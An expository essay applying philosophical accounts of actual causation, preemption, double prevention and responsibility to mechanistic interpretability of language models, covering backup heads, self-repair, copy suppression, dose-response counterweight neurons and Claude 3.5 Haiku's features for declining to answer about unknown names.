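We cannot tell the backup from the OR gate by recording only how Y varies with A and B. The verdict on what caused Y depends on whether the model includes C, and Halpern shows how much freedom this gives the modeler. In one example, lightning and a dropped match are each enough to start a forest fire. If we add a variable for "match but no lightning", the equations become those of the backup model, and lightning is the only cause. If we instead add a variable for each way the fire could have started (lightning alone, match alone, or both), lightning and the match each become full causes. Halpern calls this a feature because the choice of variables expresses what we care about.

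A researcher could calculate "B and not A" from the activations of any OR gate and, by holding it fixed, make B count as a mere backup to A, even though the two are equal causes. A sensible restriction is to hold fixed only quantities that the network computes and uses later. This allows the output of a head that responds to another head's absence, but rules out a label that the researcher calculates separately, because overwriting that label would change nothing downstream.

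### A signal and its eraser

In McGrath and colleagues' erasure circuit, a later component cancels whatever an earlier one writes. Let h be the output of a head, with an actual value of 1:

- f := −h
- y := h + f

The output y is 0 whatever h is. But if we hold f at −1 and set h to 0, y becomes −1. On the modified definition, h = 1 is therefore a cause of y = 0.

Halpern discusses a case with the same structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival under all three versions. Halpern thinks this conflicts with intuition, since the bodyguard only neutralized a threat he had triggered himself. He would avoid this verdict by also ranking situations by how normal they are, because poison without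 the antidote contradicts the story.

We can't reject the verdict on erasure just because the network would never reach the tested state by itself. The same objection applies to the backup model, where holding C at 0 while A is 0 and B is 1 contradicts the equation for C. If we banned every state that the equations would not produce, A would no longer pass the test alone, and A and B would again be joint causes.

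How we describe the outcome matters more. Suppose we want to know why an answer receives no support, meaning that y is not above 0, and h can only be 1 or 0. With f held at −1, removing h lowers y to −1, which is still not above 0, so h is not a cause of the lack of support. Likewise, if we hold the ducking fixed, the hiker survives with or without the boulder, so the boulder did not cause the survival.

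The verdict on h is acceptable as an account of how y came to be exactly 0, since two contributions canceled. But it would be a mistake to report that the model relies on h, because an engineer would then expect deleting h to cause problems, when in fact it would cause none.

### What each experiment holds fixed

Three familiar experiments test the definition's second condition, each with a different W. An ordinary ablation holds nothing fixed, a direct-effect measurement holds every other component fixed, and freezing the backups holds only the backups fixed. If the outcome changes in any of them, the single component being tested is a cause, at least relative to the value that replaced it.

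We need the intermediate experiments because some causes appear only there. Suppose an early head e feeds a name mover n, a backup k switches on when n is silent, and either n or k is enough for the right name:

- n := e
- k := 1 − n
- y := max(n, k)

Initially e is 1, so n is 1, k is 0 and y is 1.

| Experiment | Held at actual values | y after removing n | y after removing e |
|---|---|---|---|
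| Ordinary ablation | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Frozen backup | k | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effect | everything else | 0 | 1 |

The early head has no total effect, because the backup takes over, and no direct effect, because it acts only through n. Someone who ran both standard measurements would conclude that it does nothing. But freezing only the backup shows that the early head was a cause.

Conditional co-ablation removes the primary components before testing a candidate, which sets those components to values they did not have. Only the earlier definitions allow this kind of test. In the backup model, it means setting A to 0 and then testing B, which makes B look important. But B does not count as a cause of the original output, because it fails the sufficiency condition.

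With a real model, we also have to choose a yes-or-no outcome. Almost every component is a cause if φ is the exact value of a logit, but many won't count as causes if φ is that "Mary" outscores "John". When GPT-2 small's eight documented backups were frozen, removing the name movers still left "Mary" about 1.7 ahead on average, so using those backups as W often won't be enough to show that the name movers caused the win. If everything else were held fixed, removing the name movers would subtract their direct contribution of 2.52 from a lead of 2.57, which brings many prompts close to a tie.

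### Accounts that follow a path

Hitchcock's 2001 account also freezes components, but it prescribes which ones. We pick one path from the candidate to the outcome and hold everything off that path at its actual value. Halpern answers with a simple network in which A switches on both B and C, and either of them is enough to switch on D. If A is 0, everything is off, so D plainly depends on A. But if we follow the path through B, C stays on and sustains D, and if we follow the path through C, B does. Neither path reveals the dependence. (Hitchcock has a looser variant that handles this case by allowing some values that did not occur.)

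A researcher who patches an early head's connections one at a time can make this error when the head feeds two later heads and either one is enough to produce the behavior.

Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, considers another variant, which allows settings that did not occur only if every variable on the path keeps its actual value. Two people vote for a measure that needs one vote, and a machine adds up the votes. To show that the first vote was a cause, we have to remove the second, but then the machine's total drops from 2 to 1. The total lies on the path, so the first vote fails the test. Halpern considers this variant too strict. It would be unusable for transformers, because the residual stream is also a running total, and removing any head's contribution changes it.

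Andreas and Guenther's account starts by removing the information about whether the effect occurred. Like Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions, it counts each input of an OR gate as a cause.

### Who is responsible after self-repair?

McGrath and colleagues end their study of the Hydra effect by asking whether the responsible part is the attention layer that had the effect in the intact network or the circuits that compensate after its removal. They suggest that actual causality may be a useful way to approach the question but don't pursue it.

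In their toy equation for self-repair, y = x + f, x stands for the intact layer and f for the dormant backup, which can only be 0 or 1. The outcome to be explained is that y is at least 1. With x at 1 and f held at its actual value of 0, removing x lowers y from 1 to 0, so x is a cause. Switching f on while x stays at 1 only raises y to 2, so f is not a cause.

When the later head is already partly active, which heads count as causes can depend on the size of the lead we want to explain. In the earlier example, one head adds 2 to the right answer's lead, a later head adds 0.5 (or 1.7 if the first is missing), and everything else adds 1, for a total of 3.5. Suppose we ask what caused the lead to be at least 2. Removing the first head leaves 2.7, but removing it while holding the later head at 0.5 leaves 1.5, so the first head is a cause. Removing the later head leaves 3, so it isn't a cause.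 If we ask instead what caused the lead to be at least 3.2, both heads are causes, because removing either one brings the lead below that level.

So actual causality can settle the matter once we have fixed the outcome, which McGrath and colleagues' question does not specify. Even then, it identifies the causes without measuring how much each one contributed.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility for each candidate cause. The degree is 0 if the candidate is not a cause and 1/(N + 1) if it is, where N is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on the candidate.

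When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. When the vote is 11–0, five other supporters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so the degree is 1/6. At 1001–0, 500 others must switch, and the degree is 1/501. This measure builds on the 2001 definition, under which each voter in the 11–0 case is a cause. Under the modified definition, no single voter is a cause, but any six together are, and dividing one by six also gives 1/6.

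*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure matches, qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

For n heads that are each enough for an output, we must switch off the other n − 1 before one of them matters, so each has a degree of 1/n. More generally, if the output needs at least m of n active heads,

degree of each head = 1 / (n − m + 1)

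Suppose eight heads each add 1 to a lead. If the answer needs a lead of 3, each head has a degree of 1/6. If it needs a lead of 7, each head has a degree of 1/2, even though the heads do the same thing in both cases.

Chockler and Halpern propose using the measure to check fault tolerance. If three redundant states of a program each have a degree of 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two. This also works for the eight heads, but not for standby parts. In the backup model, C is actually 0, so holding it there requires no change, and A has the full degree of 1. Yet the output survives the loss of A, so an engineer would be wrong to read the 1 as a warning that A needs protection.

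In Chockler and Halpern's version, Suzy's rock arrives before Billy's. They notice that the trouble comes from removing Suzy's throw while holding fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle, even though his aim is assumed to be perfect. If we disallow that combination, we have to stop Billy from throwing instead, and Suzy's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2.

The measure also accounts poorly for the size of a contribution. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter may split his votes, the second has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because a single change (an even split) would make the lone vote decisive. By the same reasoning, a head that adds a thousandth of what its neighbor adds could have a degree of 1/2 for an answer.

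When the situation is uncertain, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Averaging a head's responsibility over many prompts works the same way. A score of 1/10 might mean that on every prompt the head was one of ten that could each have produced the answer alone, or that it was the only head producing the answer on a tenth of the prompts.

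### How the options affect the verdict

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects that whether one person's action counts as a cause can depend on which alternatives a model allows for someone else's action. In one example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given none, changing her action alone would have saved Bob. Julie is then the cause, and minimality excludes Jane because her action didn't need to change. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob would still have received a full lethal dose. Both actions must then change to save him, so Jane becomes part of the cause.

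Two heads can take the place of the poisoners, one adding 0.5 and the other 1 toward a threshold of 1. If we ablate the larger head by setting its output to zero, it is the only cause. If we instead replace its output with its average, and that average is 0.5, the smaller head becomes part of the cause too. So the smaller head's status depends on the replacement value we choose for the larger head, even though the network and prompt stay the same.

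### The cost of searching over sets

When we search for all causes, we can change each variable, hold it fixed, or leave it free to respond. With n variables, there are about 3ⁿ combinations. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 5 × 10⁶⁸, not counting the MLPs.

We can discard many of these sets, because holding a component fixed matters only if its output would otherwise change. To test one head in layer 9, we need to consider only the 24 heads in layers 10 and 11, which gives about 17 million sets. For a head in the first layer, there are 132 later heads and about 5 × 10³⁹ sets.

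Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition, so no fast general method for it is known. (The 2001 definition is harder still, because its sufficiency condition requires a second search inside the first.) A positive answer is still easy to check, since a researcher who has found the right set of variables to hold fixed can demonstrate the cause with one run of the model. To show that a head was not a cause, she has to rule out every set, so claims that a component did nothing need much more support than claims that it did something.

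*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) shows what exhaustive search can currently achieve. It applies the modified definition to a network's input features, which may depend on one another, but not to its internal components. In the paper's running example, a network gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.66, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as high. Changing "high expenses" lowers the score to 0.41, so this feature is a cause. Changing "negative cashflow" alone doesn't make the applicant low-risk, because under the paper's equations the applicant then acquires an unsecured exposure. If the applicant is held at the actual value of no unsecured exposure, the same change does alter the prediction, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

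The algorithm groups many possible sets of variables to hold fixed and calculates bounds on the network's output for the whole group. If the bounds show that the prediction always stays the same, or always changes, it doesn't have to test each set separately. Otherwise it splits the group and repeats the calculation. It found every minimal cause within three minutes per case in all tests with up to 28 variables, which give about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations. Every run timed out at 34 variables, while plain enumeration began to fail at 22.

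Of the runs that finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so a method that returns a single explanation would usually have missed at least one of them. In a case study on errors in US food-assistance payments, ignoring the dependencies between inputs raised the median number of reported causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious.

Increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units hardly affected the running time, because Strobel and colleagues treat the network as one fixed function. In a study of internal components, each component would be another variable to change or hold fixed. If each attention head is a variable, even GPT-2 small has about five times as many variables as the algorithm could reliably handle. Researchers will have to test a few promising sets of components, such as suspected backups, and a failure to find a cause among them will prove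 little.

### Different situations with the same equations

A deeper objection applies however fast the search is. McDonald explains it in *Essential Structure for Causal Models* with two stories. In one, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a window at the same time. In the other, a bodyguard adds an antidote to a king's coffee, as he does every morning. An assassin then decides at the last minute not to poison the coffee, and the king survives.

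Both stories fit the equation Z := max(X, Y) with all variables equal to 1. In the second, X = 1 means that the assassin adds no poison, Y = 1 means that the bodyguard adds the antidote, and Z = 1 means that the king survives. Billy's throw seems to be a cause of the shattering, whereas the antidote seems to have had nothing to do with the king's survival. But both are represented by Y = 1, so any rule that identifies causes from the equations alone must classify both as causes or neither.

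Hall takes such failures to show that structural equations don't distinguish between a system's default state and departures from it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, also concludes that causality involves more than the equations and adds defaults to them. McDonald resists this, partly because many kinds of norms compete to define what is normal, and partly because causation would then depend on human conventions.

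Halpern's later definition reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The antidote is no longer a cause by itself. It is only part of a cause that also includes the assassin's restraint, a result Halpern finds not so unreasonable. But each of the two rocks is also only part of a cause, so the verdict is still the same in both stories.

McDonald's own reply is that the model of the coffee is missing something. Her principle requires a model to include variables that carry part of one variable's effect on another. We can add N for the antidote neutralizing poison, which happens only if there is poison to neutralize:

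- N := Y and not X
- Z := X or N

These equations are the same as the backup model's, with the assassin's restraint in place of A and the antidote in place of the idle backup B. If N is held at 0, adding poison kills the king, so the restraint is a cause of his survival, while the antidote is neither a cause nor part of one.

In a network we can check whether such an intermediate step exists, and sometimes it doesn't. Suppose a unit fires when 1 − i + k is at least 1, where i is an inhibiting neuron that is silent on this prompt and k is an active neuron that would offset i if i fired. The unit would fire without k, so k seems as idle as the antidote. Suppose a second unit fires when a + b is at least 1, and both neurons are active. If we treat "i is silent" and "k is active" as the first unit's inputs, both units are OR gates with both inputs on. Neither has a separate neutralizing step,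 because each unit just adds its inputs.

McDonald's repair would require us to invent a variable that the network doesn't compute. It seems better to say that in both units the pair is the cause, and either member could be removed without losing the effect. If k still looks more idle than b, that is because we treat silence as the inhibitor's normal state, and the unit's equation gives us no reason to do so.

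## Removing what holds a behavior back

In Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*, Suzy pilots a bomber and Billy flies a fighter as her only escort. An enemy interceptor approaches, Billy shoots it down, and Suzy bombs her target. If Billy hadn't fired, the interceptor would have shot Suzy down, so the bombing depends on his shot, although his bullets went nowhere near the target. This is called double prevention, in which an event brings about an effect by stopping something that would have prevented it.

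Let b be 1 if Billy fires, i be 1 if the interceptor attacks, and t be 1 if Suzy hits the target:

- i := 1 − b
- t := 1 − i

In the actual case, b is 1, i is 0 and t is 1. Setting b to 0 changes i to 1 and t to 0, so an ordinary ablation shows that t depends on b. A direct-effect measurement misses this because it holds i at 0, which keeps t at 1 whatever b is. Preemption is the opposite case: the primary cause has a direct effect, but ablating it doesn't change the outcome.

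### Is this causation?

Hall says that the bombing depended on Billy's shot but that the shot did not help produce it, because no series of events ran from his gun to the target. The dependence also rested on facts outside Billy's shot and Suzy's flight. If the interceptor's pilot had been about to receive an order to turn back, both could have gone exactly as before, but the bombing would not have depended on the shot.

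Schaffer regards such cases as fully causal and calls them causation by disconnection. His best example is a gun in which a catch holds back a compressed spring. Pulling the trigger moves the catch, the spring drives the firing pin forward, and the gun fires. The trigger only removes an obstacle, but people who learn this still say that pulling it caused the shot. Schaffer adds that nerves make muscles contract in a similar way, by unblocking a process that was ready to run. If disconnection weren't causation, people would rarely cause anything by moving their bodies.

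Dowe can't count double prevention as causation without giving up his conserved-quantity theory, and he calls it quasi-causation instead. It resembles causation and is just as useful for making plans, but it consists partly of facts about what genuine causes would have done if things had gone differently.

*Causation*, a manuscript on PhilArchive that shares its title with Lewis's paper, also separates preventing and allowing from causing. In one example, a train is heading for a child, and Dick throws a switch that diverts the train. Throwing the switch matters to the child's survival only because the train is coming, so Dick prevents the child's death and allows the child to live, but he doesn't cause the child to survive. Since the gun's trigger needs pulling only because the catch is there, the same reasoning seems to imply that pulling it merely allows the gun to fire, which is hard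 to accept.

Schaffer's side of the argument looks even stronger in a neural network. Let j = 1 − i stand for the interceptor staying away. The equations become j := b and t := j, which describe an ordinary chain, although we have changed only a label. So we can't tell from the equations alone whether a component worked by supplying something or by removing an obstacle. But we can measure whether a component raises or lowers the score of a particular answer, which is what we need to know to understand how a behavior survives an ablation.

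### Copy suppression

The best-understood inhibitor in a language model is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that normally write against the right name in the Mary-and-John task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what it does in ordinary text. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier components predict "love", because that word has already appeared.
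2. The head responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this account. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except these steps, the head kept 77% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

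In the Mary-and-John task, the name movers predict "Mary" and the head suppresses that prediction. If we ablate the name movers, the head has less to suppress, and part of the lost lead returns. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in all the later heads' direct contributions after such an ablation, and the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total. The name movers had been raising the right name directly and lowering it through these heads, so ablating them removed both effects.

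The same mechanism can preserve suppression when a suppressing head is removed. Once head 7 in layer 10 has lowered a token's score, the second suppressing head, in layer 11, receives a weaker prediction and suppresses it less. If we ablate the first head, the second suppresses more.

### A scale for ablations

A single ablation can't show whether a later component switches on when an earlier one fails or was responding to it all along, because it only allows a comparison of before and after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the disturbance. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact they assert. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's spellings ("true", "True" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's.

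In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carry much of the verdict. Giving these neurons the values they take on the partner statement reduced the total margin by 53% to 57%. Intermediate and more extreme values are also possible, and each corresponds to a signed dose:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − new value) / (partner's value − original value)

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's values on the two statements. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint for both statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. A dose of −1, or full inversion, gives it its value on the other statement, so it signals the wrong verdict.

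Every ordinary ablation is some point on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose which. Suppose a neuron takes the values 4 and 0 on one pair of statements and 6 and 4 on another, so its average is 3.5. On the two true statements, the usual ablations give these doses:

| Value on the true statement | Value on the false statement | Dose from setting it to zero | Dose from setting it to its average |
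|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −1 | +0.75 |
| 6 | 4 | −5 | −1.5 |

Setting the neuron to zero inverts the signal in the first pair and goes far beyond inversion in the second. Using the average works better because it is closer to both midpoints, 2 and 5, but it still gives neither statement a dose of 0. In the real data, mean ablation sometimes gave doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Taking the replacement from a random statement in a balanced set leaves the signal alone about half the time and inverts it about half the time.

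### A constant and a gain

Ahmad and colleagues measure a later part's contribution at a given dose by running the model twice, with the core set to that dose both times. In the second run, they also replace the later part's value with the one it takes on the partner statement when the partner's core receives the same dose. The contribution is how much the verdict margin falls from the first run to the second. It is positive if the part supports the right verdict and negative if the part opposes it.

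They propose that, for doses between −1 and +1,

contribution = constant + gain × dose

The gain measures how strongly the part's contribution follows the core. A part with a positive gain is a relay, which supports the verdict more when the core does, and a part with a negative gain is a counterweight, which supports it less. The constant is the part's contribution at dose 0, where the core no longer distinguishes the statements, so it reflects information that reaches the part by other routes.

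One counterweight is neuron 8773 in the last layer of Mistral 7B. Its constant is about −0.39 and its gain about −0.40:

| Dose | Core | Contribution on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | as in the clean run | −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79 |
| +0.5 | signal halved | −0.39 − 0.20 = −0.59 |
| 0 | no signal | −0.39 |
| −0.5 | signal half inverted | −0.39 + 0.20 = −0.19 |
| −1 | signal fully inverted | −0.39 + 0.40 = +0.01 |

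The neuron's output promotes the word "false", yet it opposes the verdict on both true and false statements. It must therefore promote "false" more strongly on the true ones. Its opposition falls by half when the core's signal is removed and disappears when that signal is fully inverted.

The measurements agree closely with the line. In the clean run the neuron contributed −0.77 on true statements and −0.75 on false ones, and at full inversion it contributed +0.02 and +0.05. Ahmad and colleagues tested doses of +0.5 and −0.5 only after setting the line, and the results differed from it by at most about 2% of the neuron's whole range. The line fails at more extreme doses. At −7 it predicts +2.4, but the measured contributions were +1.4 and +1.7, so they limit the law to the range of values that the core takes naturally.

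### How well the law holds

Across the four models, Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that the core can influence. Each direction is either a neuron or one of the separate channels through which an attention head or MLP writes to the residual stream. Sixty-eight of them had a gain reliably different from zero, and of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

The figure of 68 counts directions whose gain was reliably nonzero, whether or not a straight line fitted them well. The evidence for a straight line comes from the two half doses. Lines fitted to the other three doses predicted the half-dose results to within 9% of a direction's range in the median case, and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But a curve through the same three points did better, with about a sixth of the squared error after accounting for measurement noise. The half doses also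 lie between the doses used for fitting, so predicting them is a fairly easy test. The results establish only that the response is smooth and roughly proportional, but even that is difficult to reconcile with a backup that stays off until the core's signal has almost gone.

The size of the gain also depends on the network's weights. Directions whose input weights align better with the core's output tend to have larger gains in absolute value, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Alignment doesn't predict whether the gain is positive or negative, so researchers still have to intervene to find out.

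The size of the effect differs a great deal between models. At full inversion, the strongest counterweight in Gemma 2 9B has gone past zero and supports the right verdict. Replacing its value at that point reduces the remaining margin on true statements from 1.55 to 1.08. Replacing the value of the corresponding neuron in Llama 3 8B reduces the margin only from 1.44 to 1.42.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the task and identified the components. The core was the two name movers in layer 9. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where they can respond to the core. Seven follow the law, all with negative gains. The copy-suppression head has by far the largest, at −0.89, followed by a backup head at −0.13. The other five are four more backup heads and the third name mover, which evidently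 does less when the other two do more.

Two of the remaining three heads are backups whose gains were too small to distinguish from zero. The last is the second suppressing head, whose response was curved. When Ahmad and colleagues added the copy-suppression head to the core, so that it could no longer respond freely, the second head's response became a straight line. The second head had been reacting to suppression by the first as well as to the name movers, as we would expect from the work on copy suppression.

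### Release instead of rescue

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, much of what looks like a backup taking over is a weakening of opposition to the verdict. A backup is idle in the clean run, like the second assassin while the first is at work, but a counterweight is already opposing the verdict, partly in response to the core's support for it. Ablating the core weakens that opposition, so the verdict survives better than it otherwise would. This is double prevention rather than preemption, and the ablation plays the role of Billy's shot.

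The same ablation score can mean different things depending on whether a later component opposes the core or backs it up. Suppose the core adds 3 to the margin and causes a later counterweight to subtract 1. Ablating the core lowers the margin by 2, which is its net contribution. If the core instead adds 3 and an idle backup adds 1 after its removal, the margin also falls by 2, but the core had been contributing the full 3. Freezing the later component doesn't separate the two cases, because the loss is then 3 in both. We can tell them apart by deleting the later component from the intact model, which raises the margin by 1 if it is a counterweight and changes nothing if it is an idle backup.

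A search for backups can also miss counterweights. Conditional co-ablation looks for components whose effects grow once the primary ones are removed, but the Mistral neuron's effect shrinks as the core's signal disappears.

Ahmad and colleagues also offer an explanation for why self-repair is irregular. Rushing and Nanda found that it varied so much from token to token that a single mechanism seemed unlikely. But if each ablation perturbs the model by a different amount, a mechanism with a fixed gain will produce a different response each time. This is plausible, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't repeat the earlier measurements on ordinary text, so we don't know how much of the irregularity it explains. It can't explain all of it, because some of the self-repair Rushing and Nanda measured came from the final normalization.

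### Parts that were not opposing

A negative gain means that a part's contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. Whether the part opposed the verdict to begin with also depends on the constant. According to the fitted lines, about a fifth of the 52 counterweights support the verdict in the clean run, though some only barely.

Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral 7B has a constant of +0.095 and a gain of −0.093, so it contributes +0.002 in the clean run, +0.095 when the core carries no signal, and +0.188 at full inversion. It behaves like a backup, doing almost nothing while the core is intact and supporting the verdict once the core's signal is gone, even though a straight line describes it well. The law is therefore compatible with recruitment as well as release, and telling them apart requires checking each line's value at a dose of +1, the clean run.

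The true opponents fit the new account much better. About half of them still oppose the verdict at full inversion. The largest example, another neuron in Mistral's last layer, goes from about −2.06 to −1.64 on its fitted line. Between those two doses it helps preserve the verdict only by opposing it less, and it supports the verdict only well beyond full inversion.

Earlier evidence points to a mixture in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues distinguished the suppressing heads from backup heads, which did not oppose the right name much in the intact model but began to contribute after the ablation. As a group, though, the eight documented backup heads already supported the name a little in the intact model. Their support grew steadily as Gong and colleagues turned down the name-mover heads, as a negative gain predicts.

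McDougall and colleagues' description of the two kinds of head explains how a supporter can have a negative gain:

| Kind of head | When the name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing | attends to it more | lowers its logit |
| Backup | attends to it less | raises its logit |

Removing the name movers makes a suppressing head attend to the name less and a backup head attend to it more. Both changes favor the right name and give a negative gain. In the first case the ablation weakens suppression of the name, while in the second it releases a supporting head that the name movers were inhibiting. The second case has the structure of Schaffer's gun, with the backup as the spring and the name movers as the catch. It is also preemption, because the name movers were producing the behavior and thereby keeping the backup from producing it. Double prevention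 and preemption can therefore occur together when a primary cause inhibits its own backup, so that removing the primary activates the backup by disconnection.

It isn't clear what the backup heads respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' signal that directly promotes the right name, most backup heads behaved much as before, so something else in that signal must be holding them back.

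Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a component that has no gain in the intact model and switches on only after an ablation. Their search wasn't well suited to finding one. Apart from the names task, they tested one kind of question at one token position, and they chose the 81 directions for having weights that visibly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". They could easily have missed a backup with a less readable output. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore describes the directions they chose and doesn't measure what share of all self-repair is release.

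## Missing inputs and inactive features as causes

In the escort example, an attack that never took place connects Billy's shot to the bombing. Philosophers disagree about whether such an absence can be a cause. Their usual example is a gardener who doesn't water the plants. The plants die but would have lived if he had watered them, so their death depends counterfactually on his omission.

### The gardener and the Queen

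Lewis's 1973 definition covered only events, and not watering the plants hardly seems to be one. He later extended causal dependence to the absences of events, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In *Causation As Influence* he held that an absence is nothing at all, so when an absence causes something, there are not two things for a causal relation to connect. In the gardener's case, there is only the fact that the plants would have lived if the gardener had watered them.

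The philosopher Helen Beebee denies that absences are ever causes. On her view, the plants died because of what happened inside them as they dried out, and the missing water was not a further cause. She accepts that the omission can explain the death, since an explanation can give information about an event's causes without naming one.

Dowe takes a middle position and applies his weaker relation, quasi-causation, to omissions too. On his view, drying out genuinely caused the plants' death, and the gardener's failure to water them quasi-caused it, because watering would have stopped the drying. Hitchcock notes that Dowe supports this position by appealing to an "intuition of difference". Hitchcock illustrates the intuition with another poisoning, in which an assassin poisons someone's coffee, a bodyguard who has the antidote doesn't use it, and the victim dies. The death depends on the poisoning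 and on the bodyguard's inaction in the same way, but the two seem different. Hitchcock suggests the reason is that the poisoning satisfactorily explains the death by itself, whereas withholding an antidote matters only if there is already poison to counteract. He calls the dependence on the bodyguard's inaction parasitic and leaves open whether it is genuine causation.

The best-known objection to counting omissions as causes is that there would be far too many causes. If the gardener's failure to water the plants caused their death, then so did the Queen of England's, since the plants would also have lived if she had watered them. The same is true of everyone else who could have watered them.

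Lewis accepted this consequence. He pointed out that the absence of nerve gas in the air is keeping us alive. We don't usually say so because it is obvious or beside the point, but that doesn't make it false. Beebee instead rejects all absences as causes. We single out the gardener because watering the plants was his job, and she doubts that what causes what can depend on someone's job.

Part of this dispute doesn't arise for neural networks. A silent neuron outputs zero, which is a value like any other, so we needn't decide whether an absence is a thing. The Queen of England problem is harder to resolve, because at any moment a network contains many silent parts that would have changed the output if they had been active.

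### A NOT gate

The smallest network with this problem has one input and one output:

y = ReLU(1 − x)

A NOT gate outputs y = 1 when its input x is 0, and y = 0 when x is 1. So when x is 0, the output depends on x being absent.

One common way to assign credit for an output is to multiply each input's value by the output's gradient with respect to that input. Here x has a gradient of −1 and a value of 0, so its credit is −1 × 0 = 0. The bias, the constant 1 in the formula, has a gradient of 1 and a value of 1, so it gets all the credit.

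To see what the bias contributes, we can treat it as a second variable b, so that y = ReLU(b − x):

| Bias b | Input x | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 (what actually happened) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hitchcock's poisoning example has the same equations, with the bias as the poison, x as the antidote and y as the death. Changing either variable from its value in the top row switches the output off. Both the bias and the absence of x therefore pass the ordinary counterfactual test, and both are actual causes on Halpern's definition. The credit scores correctly attribute the 1 to the bias, which supplied all of it. But they measure direct contribution, so x can score zero even though the output depends on it.

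Whether we should cite the bias or the absence of x depends on what we want to explain. The absence of x can explain why the unit fired on this input and not on another one, but the bias can't, because a trained network has the same bias on every input. If we compare the actual case with one in which x is 1, the difference in x is −1 and the slope is −1, so x gets a credit of 1, the product of the two. The bias gets no credit because it is the same in both cases.

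Ordinary ablation has the same blind spot as the gradient score, because x is already zero. We have to switch it on instead.

A slightly longer network shows that silence can also hide the contribution of a part that is active. Let k be a signal that the model recognizes a name, c a tendency to decline, and L the lead of an answer over an apology:

- c := ReLU(1 − k)
- L := 1 − 3c

If k is 0, then c is 1 and L is −2, so the model declines. If k is 2, then c is 0 and L is 1, so it answers. Removing k in the second case would make the model decline, yet k gets no credit for the answer, because small changes in k leave c at zero, so the slope of L with respect to k is zero. In the first case the slope is 3, but k still gets no credit because k itself is zero. We can reveal the dependence by ablating k when the model answers, but when it declines, k is already zero and we must inject it.

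### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found much the same arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how the active features on one prompt influence one another and the output. They tested the graphs by boosting or suppressing groups of features in the original model.

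When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The model first learned to continue text, where this guess is reasonable, and later training taught it not to guess when it acts as an assistant.

In the graph for the apology, sports features pushed the model toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that fire in almost any conversation with the assistant activate this group directly, so declining appears to be the default. A group of "unknown name" features adds to the effect. A general feature for first names and the tokens of the name itself activate these features, so they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

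When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found features for known and unknown entities in other models and shown that these features affect whether a model treats a question as answerable.

They tested this explanation by changing the known-answer and known-entity features on four prompts:

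| Question | Ordinary response | Change to the features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | declines | boosted | names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | suppressed | sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | declines | boosted | invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | names a paper he didn't write | suppressed | declines, once the suppression is strong enough |

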